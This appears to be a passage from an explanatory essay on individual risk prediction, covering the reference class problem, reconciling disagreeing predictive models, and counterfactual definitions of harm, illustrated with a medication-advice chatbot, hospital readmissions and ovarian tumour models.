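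With enough information, a forecaster might be able to give everyone a risk of 0% or 100%. Dawid thinks a risk of 5% would still be correct for someone who lacks that information. So the view doesn't require the world to contain any real chance. But the 5% has no special status, and we should stop using it if we learn that Ana takes a blood thinner.

### Whether it helps to call the risk a degree of belief

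Doctors often describe a drug as lowering "the patient's risk", as if the risk were a property of the patient's body. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, argues that this treats risk as a propensity, and that studies of groups don't measure propensities. His example is a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years if untreated and 2% do if they take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. We can learn a die's propensity by examining its faces and weight. The 3% is more like the proportion of grey balls in an urn, from which we can't learn the make-up of the ball we have drawn.

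Heart attacks may not be matters of chance, since they result from biological processes such as the rupture of a fatty plaque. If each patient's outcome is already fixed, every propensity is 0% or 100% and nobody has the average risk of 3%. Fuller also worries that giving everyone a risk of 3% turns every healthy person into a patient with something to treat, and makes it look as though every one of them would benefit from the drug.

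He proposes reading the 3% as a credence, a rational degree of belief given the evidence. Differences between patients are then no longer a source of error, because the credence is supposed to reflect our ignorance of where a particular patient falls. A doctor can compare a 3% credence without the statin to a 2% credence with it, and needn't claim to have measured anything inside the patient.

Devanesan objects that this doesn't settle which probability the doctor should believe. A rational credence has to reflect everything the doctor knows, and the patient may also be a smoker, a diabetic or an athlete, groups with different rates of heart attack. Suppose a patient takes two drugs whose separate effects we know. Their effects might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm, and Devanesan thinks no credence is rational without evidence about how the drugs interact.

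Fuller gives a partial reply in a footnote, suggesting that we start with the group's rate and update it on any independent evidence. For Ana, that would mean starting at 5% and updating on her visit to the pharmacist. But the update depends on how common such visits are among older users who had an event and among those who didn't, and the developer can learn this from only three people. So the objection seems right for Ana, though a doctor with good data on smokers with diabetes could often make the update. Fuller concedes that part of the problem remains, because the credence reflects a fact about the population and not facts particular to the person.

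### Probabilities as the predictions of a method

Höltgen agrees that nobody should look for true probabilities, but doesn't think probabilities have to be anyone's beliefs. A simple machine could take measurements, calculate probabilities and act on them without believing anything. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method that reduces the situation to a limited description and then turns that description into a number. For Angelina Jolie, the description was a woman with a particular mutation, and the number apparently came from a table of cancer rates.

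Probabilities in roulette are also relative to information. When we give each number the same probability, we treat the wheel as symmetrical and ignore everything else about the spin. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted outcomes better than these equal probabilities do, and used it successfully in casinos. The usual probabilities look objective only because hardly anyone has the information to improve on them.

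Höltgen therefore thinks that Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, provided we understand the figure as constructed rather than discovered. The reference class problem "is not actually a problem" on this account, since we can choose a method to suit our purpose. This explains how an insurer and a doctor can reasonably use different figures for the same woman. The account is less helpful when one person has to choose between two methods with equally good records.

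A method's good record is evidence about its future predictions, and the evidence is stronger when the record contains more predictions. Höltgen considers a method whose predictions are too high or too low by 20 percentage points on average across a population. That average error will appear to be below five points in fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 predictions, so a good result in a sample of 500 is reassuring if the sample is unbiased. Höltgen thinks this also gives some reason, however small, for confidence in a single prediction. The reason is very small, because the same formula gives a limit of 99% instead of 0.4% for samples of one.

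### What to tell someone about their risk

In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. According to Dawid, some people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and others thought the figure referred to the amount of rain. The standard meaning is that three in ten days like today are followed by a day with at least a trace of rain. A personal risk is just as easy to misread if nobody says which people count as like the person in question.

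Dawid thinks that anyone who speaks of individual risk should explain what they mean by it. If the risk is relative to information, the explanation has to state the outcome, the period and the facts about the person that were used to produce the figure. Höltgen's point about mortality tables implies that it should also identify the data and the method. Whoever gives the figure should be able to show that similar forecasts have matched the frequencies in suitable groups. On this view, the person has no true risk to compare the figure with.

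To assess whether Cain, a prisoner seeking parole, will commit a violent act within two years, Dawid would ideally use everything known about him. But the more detailed the information, the harder it is to make forecasts that pass the tests. An assessor might do better to use a few simple characteristics, which the law could specify, and accept a forecast that is less specific but more reliable. Cain could then appeal on the grounds that the assessor had left out something important, though he would have to make the case for it.

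By this standard, the chatbot's developer can't simply tell Ana that the system is low-risk for her. The developer could tell her that 5% of the users over 65 who followed its advice had a serious adverse event, that this figure doesn't account for her visit to the pharmacist, and that only two other users over 65 in the record asked a pharmacist.

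## Whether data can settle disagreements between models about individuals

From the same records, one developer could estimate Ana's risk at 5% using age and another at 0.4% using pharmacist visits, and their forecasts would be almost equally accurate overall. Model multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that this can happen even when two models learn from the same dataset, because training often involves chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines model multiplicity in five kinds of medical image, including X-rays and breast ultrasounds, and warns that relying on a single model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions.

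Roth and colleagues consider individual probabilities unknowable, but they argue that two people who share the same data can't keep disagreeing like this about many individuals if both are willing to change their models when the data contradict them.

Roth and Tolbert give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. If two equally good models picked very different patients, the hospital would have no good reason to help one set rather than the other. Roth and Tolbert argue that making thousands of such predictions eases the reference class problem, though we might expect it to make the problem worse. If the models disagree about many patients, those patients form a group large enough for the hospital to measure the group's readmission rate and find out which model is further off.

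### Matching many groups at once

Ana's two groups have different rates, so we can't use both as a single number for her. A model of all 10,000 users can match both rates, because it gives different people different predictions and only the average for each group has to match that group's rate. Multicalibration extends this idea to a large, specified collection of overlapping groups, and requires a model to be approximately calibrated within each. In Roth and Tolbert's version, the model's average prediction for each group must be close to the group's actual rate. The collection can include groups that depend on the model's own predictions, such as all the women to whom it gives a risk of 20%.

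Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 and showed how to achieve it. We start with any model and look for a group on the list whose average prediction is wrong. We then shift every prediction in that group by the size of the error, and repeat until we find no more groups with errors. The data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so checking a million groups takes about twice as much data as checking a thousand, as long as the smallest group doesn't shrink.

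Even so, many different models can pass. Suppose the hospital's patients fall into four equal groups:

| Patients (25% in each row) | Model A | Model B | Actually readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alone, take many drugs | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Live alone, take few drugs | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Live with others, take many drugs | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Live with others, take few drugs | 10% | 10% | 0% |

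Model A uses only whether a patient lives alone, and Model B uses only how many drugs the patient takes. Both are calibrated. If the same table holds for men and women of every age, both are also multicalibrated for any list of groups defined by sex and age. Both have a mean squared error of 0.15, but their predictions differ by 20 percentage points for half of the patients.

### How reconciliation works

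Roth and colleagues use the disagreement to find the group that the hospital should check. The two sides first decide how large a gap between predictions matters (ε) and what share of people it has to affect (α). They then find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than ε, and separate the people for whom A's prediction is higher from those for whom B's is. Otherwise, differences in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages.

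In each of these two groups, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one model must miss the actual rate by more than ε/2. The two sides measure the actual rates and find the largest error, taking group size into account. They correct the model that made this error by shifting all its predictions for that group, then compare the models again.

Suppose that for 20% of people model A predicts 0.30 and model B predicts 0.10, and that 25% of these people have the outcome. A is too high by 0.05 and B is too low by 0.15, so we raise B's predictions for this group to 0.25. B's mean squared error in the group falls from 0.25 × 0.90² + 0.75 × 0.10² = 0.21 to 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, a drop of 0.0225, or 0.15². Since the group is 20% of the population, B's overall mean squared error falls by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045.

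The same rule holds if B's predictions vary within the group. Let *f* be a person's prediction, *y* the outcome (1 or 0) and Δ the average of *y* − *f* in the group. If we add Δ to every prediction, the mean squared error in the group becomes

mean of (*y* − *f* − Δ)² = mean of (*y* − *f*)² − 2Δ × Δ + Δ² = mean of (*y* − *f*)² − Δ²

So each correction lowers the model's overall squared error by exactly the group's share of the population times the square of the gap.

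In the example, A still predicts 0.30 and B now predicts 0.25. If the two sides chose a tolerance of 0.05, they now agree, although A is still too high. With a tolerance of 0.02, they would also correct A, lowering its squared error by 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005.

The process has to end because squared error can't fall below zero and every round lowers it by at least a fixed amount. As long as the models disagree about a share α of people, the larger of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population, and one model's error there is at least ε/2. Correcting that model therefore lowers its squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round each correction slightly, which reduces the guaranteed decrease to αε²/16. If two models each start with a squared error of 0.1, and α and ε are both 0.05, the process takes at most 25,600 rounds.

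That is a worst case, and a computer could finish it quickly. For the same settings, Roth and Tolbert estimate roughly 800 rounds and at most 34,000 people, ignoring constant factors. The number of people doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much the hospital records about each patient. But neither side can have used these people's records to build its model, because a model can fit its training data well and still be wrong about everyone else.

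Roth and colleagues explain that researchers keep finding multiplicity, even though it is easy to remove, because developers usually search for the best model of one particular form, such as a short decision tree, and several models of that form can be about equally good. Correcting a model can change its form. A hospital that chose a short decision tree so that doctors could follow it might end up with a tree and a list of exceptions.

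Other people may later propose a third model, and a fourth. Roth and colleagues show that a developer can set aside one dataset and use it to judge a very large number of challenges. Anyone can challenge the model by naming a group for which they think its average prediction is wrong, and the developer corrects the model if the group is large enough and the error big enough. The method adds random noise when it checks the data, which keeps repeated challenges from exploiting quirks of the dataset. Ana could bring a challenge on behalf of users over 65, but not about herself alone, because a group of one is too small.

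### Agreement without truth

In the hospital example, both models are wrong by ten percentage points about patients who live alone and take few drugs, and about those who live with others and take many. Four corrections, two to each model, bring all these predictions to the actual rate of 20%. Each model's squared error falls from 0.15 to 0.145. The models now agree about every patient, so the process stops. Because reconciliation corrects predictions only where the models disagree, both still give a risk of 30% to patients who live alone and take many drugs, 40% of whom are readmitted, and a risk of 10% to those who live with others and take few, none of whom are readmitted.

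A third model that used both facts would expose these errors. But sometimes nobody has a better model. In Roth and colleagues' rain example, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of rain every day, so they agree from the start, even if God fixed the rainy days in advance. They would have no reason to change their forecasts unless somebody obtained God's list, which would be right every day and would let reconciliation soon correct them. Roth and colleagues say that corrections always move a model towards the truth but may stop well before reaching it. Dawid's proof that correct forecasts converge doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an endless series of forecasts.

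Reconciliation can also make models agree about a person for reasons that have little to do with that person. Suppose a new set of 10,000 chatbot users has the same rates as the first. The two developers count predictions as different if they are more than two percentage points apart, and ignore disagreements that affect fewer than 1% of users. The model that uses age gives all 400 users over 65 a risk of 5%. The model that uses pharmacist visits gives three of them, including Ana, 0.4%, and the rest 1.03%. The actual rate among the 400 is 5%, so the developers add about four percentage points to the second model's predictions for this group. Ana's figure rises from 0.4% to 4.4%, which is within a percentage point of the first model's prediction for her.

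But of the 400 people behind that correction, only Ana and two others asked a pharmacist. A third developer could give those three a risk of 2% and copy the first model for everyone else. Neither side could refute the other, because three people are too few to test.

### The objection about Kasey

Roth and colleagues present a question from Konstantin Genin as the case of Kasey. Suppose two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point about 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. If he wants to know his own risk, why should it satisfy him that the models agree about almost everyone else?

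Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But they argue that few people can be in his position, so it is practical to treat those people differently. A panel of experts could spend more time on their cases. Or, if it is clear which decision Kasey would prefer, we could use the prediction that favours him. Collecting more data would reduce the number of people in his position, though never to zero.

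This is a reasonable policy for parole, where a prisoner would want the lower estimate. It is harder to apply to Ana's medication, because she may follow dangerous advice if the lower estimate is wrong, or reject advice that would have helped if she relies on the higher one and it is wrong. An expert could ask her about things neither model took into account, but her answers would be new information and would not settle which model was right about the old information.

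The few remaining disagreements may also be unevenly spread. Roth and colleagues prove that the two models' average predictions for any group can differ by at most α divided by the group's share of the population, plus ε. If α and ε are both 1%, the averages can differ by up to 3 percentage points for a group containing half the population, and by up to 11 points for a group containing a tenth of it. For a group containing 1% of the population, the limit is above 100 points and rules nothing out, so everyone in Kasey's position could have the same rare disease.

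Who is in that position also depends on which rival model we compare. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that reconciliation typically settled most disagreements, but more survived when the rival model was chosen with a particular person in mind.

### Tests on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, were the first to try the procedure on real data. They used five public datasets, with outcomes such as rearrest, income and bad credit. To produce disagreement, they paired different types of model, or trained two models of the same type on different people or on different facts about the same people. The models in each pair had similar squared errors, but their predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people.

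In 4,517 runs, reconciliation never took more than seven rounds, although the proven limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The models generally became more accurate, and in nearly all cases the share of people they disagreed about fell to zero. In a separate experiment, the team replaced one model's predictions for a racial minority with random numbers. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the minority as the other model.

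These are good results, but the threshold for disagreement was high. Only gaps of more than 0.2 counted, so two models could score zero on this measure even if one put a person's risk at 5% and the other at 24%.

With more than two models, the order of reconciliation also affects the result. Behzad and colleagues reconciled a set of income-prediction models one after another. The final model had a squared error of 0.155 under one order and 0.146 under another, so the two final models must give at least some people different predictions. We could prefer the more accurate one, or reconcile the two with each other, but a person's prediction may still depend on choices that have nothing to do with them. Behzad and colleagues also adapted the procedure to estimates of treatment effects.

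Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) used a stricter threshold in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They trained many models on each of four datasets, kept the 25 most accurate, and counted two predictions as different if they differed by more than 0.05. Their version of reconciliation starts with the pairs that disagree most. It moves the worse model partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models, and keeps a correction only if the model becomes more accurate. The rate of disagreement fell by between 90.5% and 99.8%, while overall accuracy changed little.

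The team also compared each person's prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in a separate part of the data. By this measure, the average error fell by only 1.3% to 5.1%. Haghighat and colleagues conclude that reducing disagreement doesn't necessarily remove a bias that the models share, as happens in the first and last rows of the hospital table.

Their conclusion is right in principle, but this measure is weak evidence for it. It uses the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. If 20% of someone's 30 closest matches have the outcome, a prediction of 20% has an average error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while a prediction of 0% has an average error of 0.20. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence. Majority voting, in which each model votes yes or no and the prediction is the share of yes votes, scored best on all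 four datasets. A small improvement on this measure could mean that the reconciled models share a bias, or just that their predictions are suitably cautious.

### Ovarian tumours and 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues seem to have found the kind of widespread disagreement that Roth and colleagues say cannot last. Their models are meant to help doctors decide whether to refer a patient with an ovarian tumour to a specialist surgeon. The models use six facts, including the patient's age, the tumour's size and the blood level of a protein called CA125.

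The team trained models in 594 ways. Each combined one of 33 modelling methods, one of 6 ways of measuring the tumour and dealing with missing blood tests, and training data from one of 3 hospitals, in Leuven (Belgium), Malmö (Sweden) or Rome (Italy). They repeated each combination with 100 random training samples, which gave 59,400 models for each sample size. The 100 test patients all came from Leuven.

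The team assessed the models by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with cancer than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every patient with cancer above every patient without it scores 1. The models were very good on average by this measure, with an average AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 at every sample size, whether they differed only in their training sample or in everything.

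For individual patients they were much less consistent. The figures below are for 10,000 training cases. The middle column gives the span of the middle 95% of a patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients. The last column gives the average share of models whose decision would differ from the majority's if doctors recommended surgery at a risk of 10% or more, a common threshold.

| What varied between models | Average 95% range | Models against the majority |
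|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 0.04 | 1% |
| Measurement and missing data | 0.09 | 4% |
| Hospital | 0.11 | 8% |
| Modelling method | 0.18 | 5% |
| Everything | 0.39 | 11% |

The first three rows are for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. When everything was varied, a patient whose lowest typical estimate was 10% might have a highest typical estimate of 49%.

An average AUROC of 0.93 doesn't show that the models were equally accurate in Roth and colleagues' sense. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged while moving many patients below the 10% threshold. The average also hides a range from 0.83 to 0.98 among single models trained on 10,000 cases, some of which had no clinical value by the team's own measure. One method filled in missing blood tests with the typical value among patients with the same diagnosis,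 which a doctor could not do for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. So part of the spread comes from models we would already have reason to reject. But Barreñada and colleagues think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty, partly because every model used the same six facts.

The study is compatible with the reconciliation theorem. That theorem concerns two models of one population, with the same facts recorded about each person, after both sides have checked the models against new data and corrected them. Barreñada and colleagues deliberately varied the population and the measurements, and didn't correct any model in response to another. In the training data, 23% of tumours from Malmö were malignant, compared with 37% from Leuven and 50% from Rome. A model's risk estimates can be right for patients in Malmö and too low for patients in Leuven. Outcomes from enough new patients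 in Leuven would reveal that error, and reconciliation would correct it.

Differences between hospitals and measurements explain only part of the disagreement. When the team held both fixed and varied only the modelling method, the average range was still 0.18. The theorem does apply to this part, and implies that enough new patients would remove most of it, but finding them is difficult. The researchers had real records for only 1,122 patients from Leuven, so they used synthetic data for their larger training sets. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimated that getting models to agree to within five percentage points about 95% of people would take data on up to 34,000 people. Behzad and colleagues' tests suggest that far fewer may be enough in practice, but nobody has tried reconciliation on the tumour models.

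Agreement to within five points might not settle what to do, either. Estimates of 8% and 12% would count as agreeing, yet only the second is above the threshold for surgery. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) extends the procedure so that the two models approximately agree on both the probability and the best action for each person.

Barreñada and colleagues think using a model is justified if decisions based on it are better for patients overall, even when another equally useful model would recommend a different treatment for the same woman. They want doctors to tell patients about this uncertainty and to use the model to inform the decision, not determine it.

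No amount of data from Leuven, Malmö and Rome would settle a disagreement between models about a woman at a fourth hospital that has kept no records. The three hospitals' models may give her three different estimates, and her own hospital has no outcomes with which to correct them. Her doctors could pool the data from all three hospitals, or use only the data from the one whose patients seem most like theirs. Two doctors who chose differently would not be working from the same data in the sense the theorem requires, and the theorem provides no way to decide which population she belongs to.

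## The view that harm is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise

Even if two models agree on Ana's risk of an adverse event, we still don't know whether the advice would be to blame for it. Most of us would try to answer this by asking how she would have fared without the advice. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe it in *Counterfactual harm* as the most widely accepted definition of harm, and turn it into a formula that an algorithm could use.

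Richens and colleagues open with an example in which recovery rates alone seem to miss a difference in harm. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 also has an 80% recovery rate, but it kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues think doctors would prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody.

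Companies face the same problem when they run A/B tests, which show a random half of users a new version of a product. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a test in which half of the users shown each version click on something. The average effect is zero, but Kallus argues that this doesn't show the change is harmless, because it might have caused half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. That seems right, particularly when the outcome is as serious as a bleed.

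### How many people an action helps and hurts

If an outcome is either good or bad, the probability of benefit is the share of people who do well only with the action, and the probability of harm is the share who do well only without it. Everyone else has the same outcome either way.

Dawid and Senn use an example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. Here are two populations of 100 patients that would both produce those rates.

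| | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 21 | 0 |
| Recover only with the treatment | 28 | 49 |
| Recover only without it | 0 | 21 |
| Don't recover either way | 51 | 30 |

Every patient the treatment harms would have recovered without it. Only 21% of patients recover without it, so the probability of harm is at most 21%. It could be zero, because those same patients might all recover with the treatment too.

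The limits on benefit follow from those on harm. The 49% who recover with the treatment are the people it benefits plus the people who recover either way. The 21% who recover without it are the people it harms plus, again, the people who recover either way. If we subtract one from the other, the people who recover either way cancel out:

P(benefit) − P(harm) = 49% − 21% = 28%

So the probability of benefit lies between 28% and 49%. In general, if a share *p* do well with the action and a share *q* do well without it, then

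max(0, *q* − *p*) ≤ P(harm) ≤ min(*q*, 1 − *p*)

Suppose 5% of users over 65 have an adverse event with the chatbot's advice and 4% have one without it. Then *p* is 95% and *q* is 96%, and the advice harms between 1% and 5% of these users. At the lower limit, four in five of the events that occur with the advice would have happened anyway. At the upper limit, the advice caused all of them and prevented events in a different 4% of users.

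A larger trial can't narrow this interval, because a trial estimates *p* and *q*, which are the same for both populations in the table. With a million patients instead of 100, we would know that the limits are 0% and 21%, but the true value could still be anywhere between them. Statisticians call this partial identification. Kallus proves that even infinite data determine the share of people harmed only when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that the limits are also the same if chance plays a part in each person's outcome.

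### What we gain by knowing more about people

Although more patients don't help, more facts about each patient can. Suppose half of Dawid and Senn's patients carry a genetic marker, and the trial gives these results:

| | Recover with treatment | Recover without it | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 94% | 30% | 0% to 6% |
| No marker | 4% | 12% | 8% to 12% |
| Everyone | 49% | 21% | 4% to 9% |

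Among patients with the marker, only 6% fail to recover with the treatment, so it can't harm more than 6% of them. Patients without the marker do worse on the treatment than off it, so it must harm at least 8% of them. The limits for everyone are the averages of the two groups' limits, and they are much closer together than 0% and 21%. Kallus proves that limits calculated this way are the tightest that the recorded characteristics allow.

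An obvious policy here is to treat only the patients with the marker. Kallus shows that when each group gets the action that is better for it on average, the data can never prove that this policy harmed anyone compared with doing the opposite. The data can also rarely prove that it harmed no one. In this example, the share harmed is between 0% and 5%.

For a single patient, however, the reference class problem remains, because the probability of harm depends on which group is used to calculate it. The probability is 8% to 12% for someone known to lack the marker and 4% to 9% for the same person before testing. Learning more can even widen the interval, if it puts the patient in a group where the recovery rate is 50% with or without the treatment.

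### Using people's own choices

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, narrow the interval by combining a trial with a survey of people who choose whether to take the drug. Suppose 10% of patients in the trial die whether or not they get the drug. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% and kill another 10%. If the survey finds that nobody who is free to choose dies, the drug must affect some patients, because they must be avoiding a danger that the trial exposed them to. If instead everyone who chooses the drug dies and everyone who avoids it survives, the drug can't be saving anyone.

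Their main example uses a drug for a deadly disease. The trial results are the same for women and men, but the survey results are not:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive in the trial without it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug when free to do so | 70% | 70% |
| Survive, of those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive, of those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

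The trial alone is consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0% to 21% of either sex. By combining the trial with the survey, Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug harms exactly 21% of men and no women.

When men choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% survive, but only 49% survive when all of them take it. So at least 21% of men survive when they choose for themselves but would die if they took the drug. Only 21% survive without the drug, so the drug can't harm more than 21%.

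For women, we have to consider those who avoid the drug and those who choose it separately. Avoiders who survive make up 21% of all women (70% of 30%). The survival rate for women in the trial without the drug is also 21%, so the women who choose the drug would all have died without it, and it can't harm them. When all women take the drug, 49% survive. Choosers account for only 19 percentage points of that (27% of 70%), so the other 30 points must come from the avoiders. Since avoiders are 30% of women, all of them would survive with the drug, and it can't harm them either.

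Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man should worry about a 21% chance that it will kill him. But the drug would harm only men who don't want it, and each of them has a 70% chance of being harmed. Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a biological marker that identifies the men at risk, because withholding the drug from them would raise survival from 49% to 70%. In this example, asking each man whether he wants the drug would be enough. Dawid and Senn explain that the method treats a person's preferred treatment as another characteristic, like the genetic marker, and uses the survey to infer what the trial didn't record.

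The method gives a single number here only because two figures happen to match. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men, which is exactly the survival rate among men assigned the drug in the trial. The share could not be higher, because the method assumes that anyone who survives after choosing the drug would also survive if a trial assigned it. Mueller and Pearl mention in a footnote that they adjusted the figures slightly to get clean results. Dawid and Senn keep the same trial but change the survey, so that 20% of all patients choose the drug and recover, and 10% avoid it and recover. The probability of harm is then between 0% and 12%.

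Small departures from the coincidence make the estimate only slightly less precise. If 52% of men survived with the drug instead of 49%, the drug would harm between 18% and 21% of them, which is still a usefully narrower range than 0% to 21%.

The assumptions about people are harder to defend. The method requires a drug to have the same effect on someone who chooses it as it would if a trial assigned it to them. It also requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kind of people. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the first assumption, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond. They also acknowledge that trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2025) allows the two populations to differ, but only in ways that the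 recorded characteristics capture.

Dawid and Senn doubt that even this much similarity is common. They cite a trial of the painkiller lumiracoxib that consisted of two sub-studies with nearly identical designs. Patients differed between the sub-studies at the start, and outcomes among those who took lumiracoxib differed too. A trial and a survey would normally differ much more. People who choose to ask a chatbot about their medication may also act on its advice differently from people whom a researcher has asked to use it.

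Mueller and Pearl describe another way to get a single number, which is to assume that the action never harms anyone. The probability of benefit then equals the average effect, 28%. The survey of men contradicts this assumption, because more men survive when they choose for themselves than when they all take the drug. A developer who made this assumption about a chatbot without a survey would be assuming the answer to the question of whether it harms anyone.

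### Teaching an algorithm to avoid harm

Richens and colleagues want to measure how badly an action harms someone as well as whether it does. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and compare the action with a default action:

harm = the average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

The average is over everything that might happen to the person. Cases where the action turns out better than the default count as zero, so they can't cancel out harm in other cases. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The expected gain from an action is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so an algorithm that maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm that comes with a slightly larger increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty of λ times the harm, where a larger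 λ means a stronger aversion to harm.

Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have got. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss. One that penalises variability never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because the trade leaves the variability unchanged. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade because it always leaves Alice better off than she would have been otherwise.

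Their main theorem concerns algorithms whose objective depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome. This includes standard machine learning, even with a reward based on human feedback. For any such objective, conditions can change in a way that makes a best-scoring action needlessly harmful, meaning that another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. Retraining the algorithm under the new conditions doesn't help. The theorem requires at least three actions, including the default, none of which has a worst outcome better than another's best.

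The proof works because different amounts of harm can produce the same data. Suppose treatments A and B both have an 80% recovery rate. In one world, A harms nobody and B kills 10% of patients who would have lived. In another, the reverse is true. Every observable rate is the same in both worlds, so an objective based on outcomes must rank A and B the same way in both. If it ranks one higher, that treatment is the more harmful one in one of the two worlds.

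But an algorithm that reasons about counterfactuals would also receive the same data in both worlds. It chooses correctly only if someone gives it the right causal model, specifying how each patient would respond to each treatment. The theorem therefore shows that outcome data are not enough to avoid this kind of harm, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can avoid it by learning to reason counterfactually. It also doesn't show how likely a damaging change in conditions is, only that one exists.

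Richens and colleagues accept that the true causal model is often unavailable, and suggest using the upper limit on harm instead. This is cautious, but it loses the distinction that motivated the definition. In their example, half of patients recover without treatment, and 20% fail to recover under each treatment. The upper limit on the probability of harm is therefore 20% for both treatment 1, which harms nobody, and treatment 2, which harms 10% of patients.

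They also tested their approach on doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a statistical model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest expected improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm penalty of λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that accepting 2% less improvement could reduce expected harm by 90%.

The harm was tiny to begin with, so this trade gains less than it seems to. The paper's formula and parameters give an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an expected improvement of about 10 points. Harm here means only that symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so the calculation ignores side effects, which are a common reason for lowering a dose.

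The model also assumes that random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same at either dose, so that it cancels out of the comparison. The trials couldn't check this assumption. If the variation were independent at each dose, the expected harm would be larger, but the trial results would look the same.

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, ask which criteria a trial could evaluate without such assumptions. They consider criteria that score a decision using all of a person's potential outcomes, including the ones that didn't happen. A trial can determine which policy scores better on average only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. The principle that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one doesn't fit this form, because to know whether a treatment killed a patient, we need the patient's outcomes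 both with and without it.

Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two options, such as following the chatbot's advice or not, every score of this form ranks policies the same way as some score based on actual outcomes alone. With three or more options, the rankings can differ. A judge who can release, supervise or detain a suspect could assign a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. A trial can measure the average penalty because it depends on only one of the outcomes that didn't happen.

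### Compared with what?

A probability of harm also depends on the alternative, because, as Holland stressed, an effect is always relative to another cause. Suppose trials show that 5% of users over 65 have an adverse event with this chatbot's advice, and give these rates for three alternatives:

| Alternative | Event rate with the alternative | Harmed by this chatbot | Spared an event by it |
|---|---|---|---|
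| No advice | 4% | 1% to 5% | 0% to 4% |
| Another chatbot | 7% | 0% to 5% | 2% to 7% |
| A doctor | 2% | 3% to 5% | 0% to 2% |

More facts about the users could narrow the intervals within each row, but no data could tell us which row to use.

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to whoever is asking the question, and think that the context usually makes it clear. A stranger who doesn't give you a set of golf clubs hasn't harmed you, but a shop assistant who withholds the clubs you paid for has. When a passer-by doesn't treat a sick person, we compare this with no treatment and find no harm, but when a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment, we compare the neglect with that treatment. In these cases we choose the baseline by what the person was obliged to do. It is less clear what a chatbot owes its users. Its developer might point out that many of them would otherwise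 have had no advice at all, while a regulator might expect it to advise them as well as a pharmacist would.

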